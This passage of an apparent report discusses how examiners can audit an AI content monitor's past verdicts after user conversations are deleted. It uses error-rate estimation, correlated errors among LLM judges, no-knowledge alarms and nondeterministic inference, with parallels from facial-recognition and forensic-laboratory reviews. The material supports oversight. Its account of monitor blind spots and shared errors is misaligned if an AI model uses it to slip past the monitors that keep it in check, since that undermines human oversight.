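The method depends on three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out. The prevalence must differ between the populations, each test must have the same error rates in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that conditional independence means that, once you know whether an animal is infected, the result of one test does not help you predict the result of the other.

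*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses the same idea to check whether a model's scores are well calibrated. Groups of items with different scores replace the two herds of cattle, and two sets of unreliable labels replace the medical tests. An examiner could try this on a log that contains one monitor's scores and two other monitors' verdicts.

Dawid and Skene published another method in 1979, in a study of doctors' errors when nobody knew the right diagnoses. It typically starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each judge errs and uses those error rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. This method also gives each interaction a probability of being a violation, so it could help an examiner decide which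 old verdicts to doubt.

In their basic forms, both methods require the monitors to make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are 1,000 violations, and two monitors each catch 500 of them with no false alarms. If their misses are independent, about 250 violations will be caught by both. The examiner sees that the second monitor caught half of what the first caught, infers a sensitivity of 50%, and correctly concludes that there were 1,000 violations.

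Now suppose the same violations are easy for both monitors to detect, and each monitor catches 500, including 400 that the other also catches. The examiner infers a sensitivity of 80% and a total of only 625 violations. That total is 375 too low, and the monitors look much better than they are.

AI monitors are likely to share mistakes in this way. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists several reasons, including similar training data, similar designs and reused instructions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine AI models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

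Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to by dividing *k* by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The Dawid-Skene method and another way of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel had lost through shared errors.

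More capable models may be worse in this respect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

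Using monitors from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same one, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found more shared errors among models from the same developer. Pairing a leading model with a smaller open-weight model worked much better, with an average correlation of 0.07. These studies tested judges on comparing answers and sentences, not on detecting violations, so the exact figures may not apply to monitors. But an examiner should not assume independence without checking it on labelled examples.

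### Proving that a monitor is wrong

If two monitors return different verdicts on the same conversation, at least one of them must be wrong, even if their errors are correlated. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole set of verdicts.

The examiner first chooses a minimum standard, for example that each monitor must be right about at least 90% of the violations and at least 90% of the harmless conversations. For every possible number of violations, the examiner then checks whether all the monitors could have met the standard, given their verdicts. If no number works, at least one monitor fell below the standard. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this a no-knowledge alarm because it requires no knowledge of the right answers.

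Suppose two monitors read the same 1,000 conversations, and the first flagged 100 while the second flagged 400. If the first monitor caught 90% of the violations, there were at most 111 of them, because it flagged only 100 conversations. At least 289 of the second monitor's flags were then false alarms, which is about a third of the harmless conversations. The two monitors therefore can't both have met the standard. The examiner still doesn't know which one failed, because it could be the second if there were 100 violations or the first if there were 400.

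In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrated the alarm on 25 pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 and a group of researchers had each chosen the better response in every pair or declared a tie. GPT-4 declared 3 ties and the researchers 10. The totals alone show that GPT-4 and the researchers cannot both have been more than 46% accurate on all three kinds of answer.

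The alarm can't detect a mistake that all the monitors share. If two monitors with the same blind spot agree on every conversation, the log is consistent with both being perfect. Correlated errors make the alarm less useful, but they can't cause false alarms.

It also works less well when violations are rare. Suppose one monitor flags 2,000 of a million interactions and another flags 10,000. There might be 2,000 violations, all of which both monitors caught, plus 8,000 false alarms from the second monitor. Those false alarms would be less than 1% of the harmless interactions, so both monitors could still meet the 90% standard.

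The examiner could solve this by setting separate standards, requiring each monitor to catch at least 80% of violations and wrongly flag no more than 0.2% of harmless interactions. If the first monitor caught at least 80%, its 2,000 flags would mean there were at most 2,500 violations. The second monitor would then have raised at least 7,500 false alarms, or about 0.75% of the harmless interactions, so at least one monitor must have fallen short.

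Even then, the monitors may not be the cause. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that the alarm depends on the assumption that every question has a right answer. If a company's policy was so vague that careful reviewers would disagree about many of the conversations, the policy could set off the alarm. An examiner would have to read the conversations to find out whether it did.

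## Can a monitor be tested again without its original inputs?

An examiner who knows a monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can correct old counts of violations without reading the deleted text. If nobody measured those rates at the time, the examiner may still be able to measure them now, because a company can keep the monitor after deleting its users' conversations.

Repeating a decision requires giving the monitor the same input again. To repeat the chemical weapons flag on account 58213, the examiner would need the question about garden chemicals, which the company has deleted. The examiner could still measure the monitor's accuracy by giving it other inputs with known right answers and counting its mistakes. This requires the version of the monitor that flagged the account, but no data from the account itself.

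British police forces have faced this problem for years with live facial recognition, because their cameras scan thousands of people and the software immediately deletes the facial data of nearly all of them. A court ruled in 2020 on what a force must do to check such software for bias, and researchers have since tested it in real crowds.

### What a company has to keep

A monitor's verdicts depend on more than the model.

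| What to keep | Why the examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), or a fixed version that the provider still runs | A newer model makes different mistakes |
| Prompt | A general-purpose model used as a monitor gets its instructions from the prompt |
| Policy text | People who label the test cases have to apply the rules of the time |
| Threshold for each category | It decides which scores become flags |
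| Preprocessing | Software may shorten, split or translate a conversation before the monitor reads it |
| Software settings | They control, for example, how many messages the monitor reads together and what happens after an error |

Hardly any of this is about users, so the GDPR's storage limits are a much smaller obstacle than for conversations. One exception is a prompt that contains examples copied from real chats.

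A company that rents its monitor can't keep the weights, so it can retest an old version only if the provider still offers it. Otherwise, the company has to rely on results it saved from tests run while the monitor was in service.

### Why the same input can get a different answer

A second run might not produce the same answer, even with the original text and everything in the table. Language models normally generate text with some randomness. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the model always output the word it ranks highest, but the answers still vary. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, summarises an explanation of this that Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025.

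Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result back to 100, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which numbers are added. According to a passage from the Thinking Machines article quoted by the blogger Willison, answers vary mainly because server load, and therefore batch size, changes. Other users' requests can thus change the last digits of a calculation. Occasionally this changes which word ranks first, and every later word may then differ.

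Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. When the software did the calculation the same way regardless of batch size, all the outputs matched. Morph puts the overhead at about 34%, which may be too much for a monitor that reads all of a company's traffic.

Eighty different texts can still produce the same verdict, since two differently worded explanations can both end in a flag. A verdict is most likely to change when the score is close to the threshold, as in the garden chemicals case, where the score was 0.81 and the threshold was 0.80. If a second run gave 0.79, the examiner couldn't conclude that somebody had altered the log. This variation is less of a problem when measuring error rates, because the examiner can run every test case several times and average the results.

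### Choosing the test cases

Engineers can test a monitor in service by slipping seeded test cases into live traffic, much as some forensic laboratories slip test samples into examiners' ordinary work. This checks the whole system as well as the model. A harmful test message sent from a contractor's account would probably have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were not running on that account. Testing the classifiers afterwards would have shown only how well they worked when switched on.

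Later tests have advantages too. By then the examiner may know what to look for, such as a new slang term that users adopted in March, and can write test cases for it. The old monitor can't have learned the answers in training if the cases were written afterward.

In both kinds of test, the test cases may not resemble the lost traffic. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of plainly worded violations but only 20% of those in coded language. If nine in ten test cases are plainly worded, the measured sensitivity is 87.5%. If only four in ten of the real violations were plainly worded, the true sensitivity was 50%. An examiner who knew the real mix could correct for the difference, but the log doesn't reliably show that mix because the monitor didn't flag most of the coded violations.

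### What South Wales Police could not show

Live facial recognition works much like an AI monitor. The software compares each passing face with a watchlist, which may include suspects and missing people, and calculates a similarity score. If the score exceeds a threshold, an officer gets an alert and checks the two images.

South Wales Police ran about 50 trials of facial recognition in 2017 and 2018 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges challenged the trials in court. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), if a face didn't match the watchlist, the software immediately deleted the image and the biometric data (measurements of the facial features). If a face triggered an alert, the force deleted the image within 24 hours. It kept the match report, which included the name of the person on the watchlist,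 and ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days.

Bridges argued, among other things, that the force had not checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. A police officer, Dominic Edgell, had reviewed the alerts from about a year of trials:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 188 | 102 |
| Correct | 64 (34%) | 18 (18%) |
| False | 124 (66%) | 84 (82%) |

Edgell classified 98% of the correctly matched people and 98.5% of the falsely matched people as "white north European", and saw no sign of bias. The Court of Appeal did not accept this as an answer, because Edgell didn't know the race or sex of everyone the cameras had scanned.

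Women accounted for 40% of the false alerts in the table, but whether a woman was more likely than a man to trigger one depends on how many of each were scanned. If half the people scanned were women, a woman was about a third less likely than a man to trigger a false alert, but if only a fifth were women, she was 2.7 times as likely. The table's percentages don't help because they measure the software's precision, which also depends on how many men and women on the watchlist walked past.

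The force's lawyer argued that nobody could obtain the missing information, precisely because the force deleted the data to protect people's privacy. The court agreed, but replied that the software might still have a built-in bias, which somebody needed to test for. (In principle, the force could have counted the women in a sample of the CCTV footage before deleting it, although ethnicity is harder to judge from a video.)

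Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must consider how their policies affect different groups. The court held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was not unacceptably biased. Neither the confidentiality of the manufacturer's training data nor the officers' checks of each match before acting on it excused this failure. The court also ruled that the force's use of the technology violated the right to private life.

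The court treated deletion as a safeguard and testing as a separate duty. It did not find that the software was biased, and it did not tell the force to keep more facial data. The duty to test doesn't apply to private AI companies, but the court's reasoning suits them well. A company that deletes its users' conversations to protect their privacy can still test its monitor on other material.

### Known faces in the crowd

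*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports such a test by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. NPL tested NEC's NeoFace software, which South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police used.

In July and August 2022, 405 participants walked past the cameras during five real police deployments in London and Cardiff, among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. Most of the participants came from acting agencies, and the rest were police cadets. After each walk, staff scanned a barcode on the participant's badge, so the researchers knew who had passed and when.

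The participants weren't on the live watchlist, because their alerts would have disrupted the police operation. Instead, the police saved the video and NPL replayed it through the software. To count misses, the researchers used a watchlist of the participants and about 178,000 custody photographs. To count false alerts, they took the participants off the watchlist, so any match with one of them was a mistake. Each count covered about 4,000 walks. The researchers ignored matches with the public because they couldn't tell which were correct.

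| Threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | False alerts, watchlist of 178,000 | False alerts, estimate for a watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | Below 0.004% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Below 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.60, less strict face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |

The second column is the software's sensitivity, which South Wales Police could not have calculated from its alerts. The two rows for 0.60 show why a company should preserve settings as well as the threshold. With the threshold unchanged, the share of people the software recognised rose by four percentage points when the researchers made it less strict about which faces it would process.

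The test also allowed a comparison between groups because participants had stated their own ethnicity and gender. At a threshold of 0.60, with less strict face detection, the software recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everyone else on 90%. Mansfield calls the system equitable at this setting because the difference was not statistically significant. But the p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit, and the result does not prove that the software recognised both groups equally well.

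False alerts were clearly uneven across racial groups at low thresholds. At 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 participants, 22 of whom were Black, although Black participants made 29% of the walks. At 0.60, with less strict detection, it wrongly matched four Asian participants, three Black participants and no white ones. Those numbers are too small to establish a difference or rule one out.

Street conditions also mattered. On the most crowded day, the software recognised participants shorter than 170 cm on 77% of their walks and taller ones on 91%, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. A test on an empty street would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, an AI monitor that does well on short test messages may miss a violation in a 200-message conversation.

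Mansfield's results can't show whether the software was biased when Bridges brought the case. According to evidence in that case, NEC typically released a new version every year, and earlier versions had performed much worse. At four previous deployments, they recognised about 72% of people on the watchlist and raised a false alert for about 1 in 1,000 people who weren't on it. NPL would have needed a preserved copy of the 2017 software to measure it.

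### The same video, different software

NPL gave the Metropolitan Police the video, the photographs and the right answers for future tests. Participants had agreed to this, so the police could keep the material beyond the 31 days they normally keep such footage. An AI company could similarly pay people to write conversations for a permanent test set.

The National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the dataset to test the software that searches the Police National Database. A second report by the laboratory (2025) covers software that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans to use in a new national service. In its summary of the first test, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the government acknowledges bias in the database's software and says that ministers have asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

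The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) replayed the 2022 video through the software that Essex Police uses. At the force's threshold of 55 (on a scale from 1 to 100), the software recognised 89% of watchlisted people. With a watchlist of 1,800, the estimated false-alert rate was 1 in 57,000. At thresholds of 50 and below, false alerts differed significantly between groups. At a threshold of 50, with a watchlist of 180,000, the false-alert rate was 1.71% for Black participants, 0.20% for Asian participants and zero for white participants.

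Researchers at Cambridge University got a very different result. They sent 188 actors past the cameras at a live deployment (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). At the same threshold of 55, the software recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

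Inferences from the force's records depend heavily on which of these figures is used. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists 350 positive alerts and 4 false ones from 76 deployments. If all 350 were correct and the software recognised 89% of the watchlisted people who walked past, then about 390 walked past and it missed about 40. If it recognised 50.7%, about 690 walked past and it missed about 340.

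The Cambridge figure is probably the better guide for Essex, because it comes from the force's own set-up. NPL's video showed London and Cardiff on bright summer days. The participants' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as their walks, whereas real custody photographs can be years old.

NPL's false-alert rate doesn't fit the Essex records well either. Cameras in Essex had scanned about 2.59 million faces, so a rate of 1 in 57,000 would mean about 45 false alerts instead of the 4 recorded. The force's watchlists may have been shorter than 1,800 entries, or its cameras may have counted some people several times. NPL's estimate is also uncertain, since it is based on seven false alerts from three people.

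The studies also differed on bias. Both found that the software recognised Black men more often than any other group, but only the Cambridge study found a statistically significant difference. Computer Weekly quotes Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, as saying that a Black offender was more likely to be identified as on a watchlist.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the force paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results and asked the police's chief scientific adviser to interpret both studies. The adviser recommended against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional reason, and found no support in the results for setting it above 55. The force kept its threshold of 55. It resumed deployments in April 2026 and, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with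 57 arrests, no false matches*, had no false matches in the next 353,000 scans.

Essex Police had earlier justified its settings with the wrong test. The campaign group Big Brother Watch noticed that the force had promised a threshold of "0.6 or above", a figure from NPL's test of NEC's software. A threshold can't be interpreted without knowing which version of the software produces the scores, so a log should record both.

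The rules on testing live facial recognition are still loose. The College of Policing suggests in its guidance that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in most situations. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends routine tests for bias. But Jennings notes that the technology has no nationally agreed standard and that, until very recently, it had no approved or mandatory test. The police commissioners' association APCC (2025) reported that a consultation on police use of the technology opened in December 2025.

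### From an error rate to one person's verdict

Error rates can give the probability that an old flag was correct. Suppose police scan 30,000 people, 10 of whom are on a watchlist of 10,000. If the software recognises 89% of those 10 and raises a false alert for 1 in 6,000 of the others, the police can expect about nine correct alerts and five false ones. Each alert has about a 64% chance of being right. That might be a reason to reopen all fourteen cases, but it doesn't show which five people the software wrongly matched.

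The average can also be misleading for a particular person, because some people have a far higher risk of a false alert than the published rate. In Mansfield's test at 0.60, with less strict detection, all twelve false alerts came from seven of the 405 participants. In a separate test on still photographs, the software matched one participant with five different strangers, and the researchers could not explain why.

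The same could happen to a nurse who often asks a chatbot about overdoses. A monitor might wrongly flag one harmless conversation in 1,000 on average but many of the nurse's. If the company had preserved the monitor, an examiner could run it on 100 harmless questions written about drug doses and count the flags. If the monitor flagged 40, the old verdict against the nurse would look doubtful, but the examiner still wouldn't know what the nurse had asked.

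## How do forensic laboratories re-examine old findings?

Crime laboratories and courts have been reopening old test results for decades, often after the police have thrown the evidence away. A laboratory report is much like a monitor's verdict, since it gives a conclusion about material that few people besides the analyst saw. Later examiners have usually had to rely on whatever somebody happened to keep, such as a scrap of cloth, a maintenance record or a trial transcript.

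### Breath tests without the breath

In 1980 and 1981, California police stopped four drivers in separate incidents and had them blow into an Intoxilyzer, a machine that uses infrared light to measure alcohol. All four readings were well above 0.10%, the level at which state law presumed a driver was drunk. After each test, the machine pumped out the breath, as it always did. The drivers argued that the police should have saved samples of their breath so they could challenge the results.

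The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *California v. Trombetta* (1984). The Court held that the Constitution requires police to preserve evidence only if its value to the defence was apparent before they destroyed it and the defendant has no other reasonable way to get comparable evidence. The breath samples met neither condition.

The Court thought that a saved sample would nearly always have confirmed the reading. It also found that the drivers had other ways to challenge the machine's accuracy. The drivers and their supporters had identified only three kinds of fault: poor calibration, operator error, and interference from radio waves or from chemicals in dieters' blood. California calibrated each machine weekly and let defendants inspect the machine, the calibration results and some of the samples used for calibration. Defendants could also question the officer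 who ran the test, or give evidence that they had been dieting.

An AI company could use the same argument to justify keeping its monitor and deleting the content, but it is weaker for AI monitors. In a footnote, the Court accepted that a sample matters more when the machine is less reliable, and about half of the alarms that Yan and colleagues examined were false. A breath machine also measures a single quantity, so one that reads a known sample correctly will probably read the next driver's breath correctly, whereas a monitor can pass thousands of test cases and still misclassify a question about garden chemicals.

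The drivers could have chosen a blood or urine test instead, and the state would have kept those samples automatically. But nobody had told them this, so the Court refused to hold their choice against them. By the same reasoning, a company shouldn't defend its deletions by pointing to an appeal procedure that its customers have never heard of.

### The missing calibration failures

The reasoning in Trombetta depends on honest calibration records. In Massachusetts, the state police's Office of Alcohol Testing certified every breath-test machine once a year. About 600 defendants challenged one model, the Alcotest 9510, and a judge ordered the office to produce all its certification worksheets since 2011. The office handed over 1,976 worksheets, only 11 of which recorded a failed calibration, and deliberately withheld another 432 that recorded failures.

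Including the withheld worksheets raised the share of failures from 0.6% to 18%. The supervising scientist considered the failures irrelevant because no machine went into use until it had passed. But a machine that failed its annual check could have been giving wrong readings for some time before. The concealment came to light in August 2017, after an employee of the office testified about one machine. Around the same time, the defendants received far more worksheets in response to a separate records request.

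The office also had no written calibration procedure until September 2014. Staff passed the steps on by word of mouth, so even a complete set of worksheets would not have shown that everyone tested the machines the same way.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023) that the office's misconduct had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants. They can ask to withdraw their guilty pleas without proving misconduct in their own cases, and prosecutors can't use Alcotest 9510 results from June 2011 to April 2019 at a new trial. Defendants must show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about the misconduct. Lindsay Hallinan could show this because her lawyer had told her that her reading of 0.23%, nearly three times the legal limit, made the case unwinnable.

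Most of the 27,000 readings may well have been accurate, since WBUR (2023) reported that most of the tests had no calibration problem. But nobody could retest the breath, and the office had discredited the records that would normally have substituted for a retest. The court therefore excluded the accurate results along with the faulty ones. An AI company that hid its monitor's failed accuracy tests could likewise be left with years of verdicts that nobody had reason to trust.

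The court refused to dismiss all the drunk-driving cases, because prosecutors can also prove the offense with an officer's observations or a roadside sobriety test. In drug cases, prosecutors often can't prove that a powder was illegal without the laboratory's certificate. The court had thrown out whole groups of convictions after an earlier scandal in which a chemist consumed drugs sent in for testing. An account ban based on a single flag is more like the drug cases, because the company has no other evidence once the flag is in doubt.

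Silvia (2023), who had been one of the lead prosecutors in the litigation, expected in *Breath Test Litigation Update* that judges would have to weigh the remaining evidence case by case. Silvia also thought the office's problems had probably begun before 2011, which would put results from an older machine in doubt too. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) was still considering how to apply the ruling to a driver whose case had begun twelve years earlier.

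### Losing evidence in good faith

In October 1983, a man abducted and sexually assaulted a ten-year-old boy in Tucson, Arizona. The police refrigerated the swabs a doctor took, but not the boy's clothing. A police criminologist first tested semen stains on the clothes about 15 months later and could not establish the attacker's blood group. The boy had picked Larry Youngblood out of a set of photographs, and a jury convicted Youngblood, although experts testified that earlier tests on properly stored samples might have cleared him.

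In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The majority ruled that police who fail to preserve potentially useful evidence violate a defendant's right to due process only if the defendant can show they acted in bad faith. It did not want to oblige the police to keep everything that might conceivably matter in a prosecution, and it considered the failure to refrigerate the clothes merely negligent.

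Justice Blackmun, dissenting, argued that a trial can be unfair whether the police were malicious or merely inept. He also doubted the rule would be easy to apply, asking whether an officer too lazy to walk to the evidence refrigerator was acting in good faith. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but not the rule, because losing evidence could be serious enough to make a trial unfair even without bad faith. He gave weight to the fact that the trial judge had told jurors they could assume the lost evidence would have counted against the state.

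A later critique, *Reimagining Youngblood's Bad Faith Requirement*, points out that direct evidence of what officials intended rarely exists, and that prosecutors are unlikely to hand it over if it does. It proposes shifting part of the burden of proof away from the defendant. The National Center for State Courts lists Connecticut and Tennessee among the states that already give defendants more protection. Judges there weigh several factors under their state's constitution.

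Bay (2008), in *Old Blood, Bad Blood, and Youngblood*, notes the irony that this rule grew out of the conviction of an innocent man. In 2000, DNA testing of the surviving evidence cleared Youngblood. The method was not available at his trial, so the police could not have known in 1983 how much the samples would later reveal.

The constitutional rule binds governments, not AI companies, and civil lawsuits have their own rules on preserving evidence. Bad faith would also be of little use as a standard for judging a company's records. A company that deletes every chat after 30 days on a fixed schedule is not trying to hide anything, but a customer wrongly flagged by its monitor still loses the evidence.

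Blackmun's alternative would suit monitors better. He wanted the police to keep physical evidence that could identify the criminal, and so clear a defendant, if nothing comparable was likely to be available. They could discard it after carrying out the proper tests. Once they had arrested a suspect, they could also warn the defence that they planned to discard the evidence, and after a reasonable time the defence could become responsible for preserving it. Similarly, an AI company could tell customers about a flag before deleting the flagged chat, so that they could save a copy, dispute the flag or, in Europe, demand that the company keep the chat for a legal claim.

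### The samples in Virginia's files

Mary Jane Burton was a serologist, someone who tests blood and other body fluids, at Virginia's state crime laboratory in the 1970s and 1980s. Blood typing at the time could rule a suspect out, but otherwise it only placed the suspect in a large group of people who might have left a stain. Burton left samples in her case files, where they remained until DNA testing could give a much more precise answer. Her work led to 13 exonerations, according to WKAR's *A crime lab scientist's work exonerated 13 people* (2023).

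The old files also let researchers estimate how often the courts had convicted the wrong person. The National Institute of Justice's *Research on DNA's Role in Uncovering Wrongful Convictions* (2012) describes a sample of 634 homicide and sexual assault cases from 1973 to 1987, involving 715 convicted people. Roman, Walsh and colleagues analysed the DNA results for the Urban Institute, a research organisation, in *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (2012). They found support for exonerating at least 38 people, according to the Associated Press' *Study Va DNA tests show scale of bad convictions* (2012).

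The 38 are about 5% of the 715 people, but the percentage depends on how one counts inconclusive results. In two-thirds of the cases, the test couldn't establish whether the DNA came from the convicted person, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Studies what percent of convictions are mistaken* (2012). Dividing by all 715 treats everyone without a clear result as guilty. If only about a third had a usable result, the 38 would be about 16% of that group. For sexual assaults alone, Roman and colleagues gave a range of 8% to 15%.

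They also acknowledged that evidence outside the laboratory's files might still point to the convicted person, although they expected this to be rare. A follow-up study, *Estimating prevalence wrongful convictions*, therefore added court information and estimated that 11.6% of 714 murder and sexual assault convictions were wrongful. Gross (2017), in *New Study Estimates Rate of False Convictions at 11.6%*, said this might be too high and saw a growing consensus on a rate of 1% to 5% for serious felonies in general. Gross also noted that DNA testing before trial now routinely clears innocent rape suspects, so the Virginia figure is a poor guide to recent convictions.

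If the files had contained only Burton's findings, researchers could have counted how often she reported that a suspect's blood type matched, but they could not have determined how often those suspects were innocent. An examiner who has an AI monitor's flags but none of the flagged content faces the same problem.

Burton's own work later came under suspicion. Gina Demas, who trained under her in the 1970s, accused her of skipping critical controls, pushing her tests beyond their limits and falsifying results. The journalists Tessa Kramer and Sophie Bearman investigated for the podcast *Admissible* and, according to WKAR, found paperwork in Demas' old files supporting the claim that Burton had altered results.

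These accusations cast more doubt on the convictions that relied on Burton's findings than on the exonerations. The DNA laboratories tested the stored material themselves, so their results depend only on whether she put the right material in the right file, not on whether she read her blood tests correctly. A reviewer of one of these convictions can compare Burton's finding with a new test if a usable sample survives, but otherwise has to rely on paperwork, some of which is also missing. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *SAC Review Committee Presentation* lists records the department doesn't have, including Burton's personnel file and any documents about complaints against her.

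The review is now under way. WVTF's *Landmark DNA case is among Virginia executions being examined* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Virginia named eight men whose cases it would re-examine, all of whom it had executed between 1986 and 1998. WMRA's *Virginia State Crime Commission appoints panel to review Mary Jane Burton cases* (2026) reports that a panel appointed in September will review more than 300 cases.

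### What transcripts revealed about hair comparison

Before DNA testing of hair became routine at the FBI in 2000, its examiners often compared hairs under a microscope and then testified about whether a hair from a crime scene could have come from the defendant. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* describes a review of this work that identified nearly 3,000 cases. By April 2015, the FBI had reviewed more than 500 of them, mostly by reading transcripts of the examiners' testimony.

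Examiners gave testimony that counted against the defendant in 268 of the trials, and that testimony contained erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). Biometric Update's *FBI made forensic errors in hair analysis for decades* reports that at least 35 of the defendants received death sentences, and that the FBI found errors in 33 of their cases. According to NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), 26 of 28 examiners made erroneous statements in testimony or in laboratory reports.

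Reviewers could find these errors without the hairs, because the errors were in the examiners' reasoning. Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017) explains that some examiners had stated or implied that a hair came from one particular person. Hairs are not distinctive enough to show that, even under a powerful microscope. Others had attached a probability to a match without a scientific basis.

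But reviewers couldn't tell from a transcript whose hair it was. An examiner could be right or wrong about the defendant whether or not they exaggerated. Finding out would require a DNA test of the hair itself, or other evidence. The 96% is therefore the share of these trials with flawed testimony, not the share with an innocent defendant. When a defendant had pleaded guilty, there was no testimony, so reviewers had only the original laboratory report.

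A log that contains only verdicts is even less informative than such a report. If the monitor also wrote explanations, an examiner could check them for the same kind of overstatement. For example, if the note on the garden chemicals flag had read "The user asks about storing chemicals and is therefore preparing an attack", an examiner could tell that the reasoning was bad without seeing the user's question. But a bad explanation doesn't prove that the verdict was wrong, and a language model may give a plausible explanation that isn't what caused its verdict.

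### Houston's fake cases

Accredited crime laboratories test their analysts regularly, but the analysts normally know when they are being tested, so they may work more carefully than usual. The test cases may also be easier than real ones. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced fake cases into its toxicology section in September 2015 and into firearms and drug analysis soon afterwards. A year later, the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) extended the programme to DNA and fingerprints.

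The centre's quality staff prepare a case with a known answer, disguise it as ordinary evidence and submit it through the normal workflow. The analyst handles it like any other case and reports a result, which the quality staff compare with the known answer. This tests the whole process, including how staff receive, label and store the evidence. From 2015 to 2018, analysts completed 901 of 973 blind samples and recognised only 51 as tests.

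The difficulty of the samples also matters. In blood alcohol testing, the centre submitted 317 fake cases in just under three years. Of these, 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained it at one of five target levels. The lowest was 0.08, the usual legal limit for drivers in the United States. At that level, a small measuring error could change the outcome. A company testing an AI monitor should likewise include conversations that score close to the threshold.

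The firearms section, whose examiners judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge, received 51 fake cases between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners reached 570 conclusions, and the centre rated none of them unsatisfactory. But when the right answer was a definite yes or no, they called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive. An error rate that leaves out these answers makes the examiners look more capable than they are. Still, it's better for an examiner to admit doubt than to guess, and many AI monitors can't give an inconclusive answer.

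Finding no errors in 51 cases is limited evidence of a low error rate. If examiners made a mistake in one case out of 20, they would still get through 51 cases without one about 7% of the time. The 570 conclusions provide somewhat more evidence, but conclusions from the same case are not independent, because one badly marked bullet can make several comparisons difficult.

*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that such a programme can supply the error rates that judges need to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. The 1993 Supreme Court case *Daubert* made judges responsible for this decision. The results also remain useful after the police have disposed of the real evidence. A defence lawyer who questions a firearms report from 2018 could ask how the section performed on its fake cases that year.

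The centre applies the same idea to second opinions in its firearms section, where a second examiner checks evidence without knowing what the first one found. Ideally, people who re-read flagged AI conversations should not see the monitor's label and score first either. A reviewer who sees "chemical weapons, 0.81" before reading the question about the garden shed may read it more suspiciously, which would make the monitor's precision look too high.

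### Working rules for AI monitors

| Forensic practice | What it makes possible later | Equivalent for an AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep part of every sample | Retesting an individual case with a better method | Keep the content behind serious decisions, such as account bans, for as long as people can dispute them |
| Keep all calibration records, including failures | Finding periods when the results were unreliable | Save every accuracy test, with the procedure and the monitor's version and settings |
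| Record how the analyst reached the conclusion | Finding overstated or invalid reasoning | Keep the monitor's written explanation, without personal details where possible |
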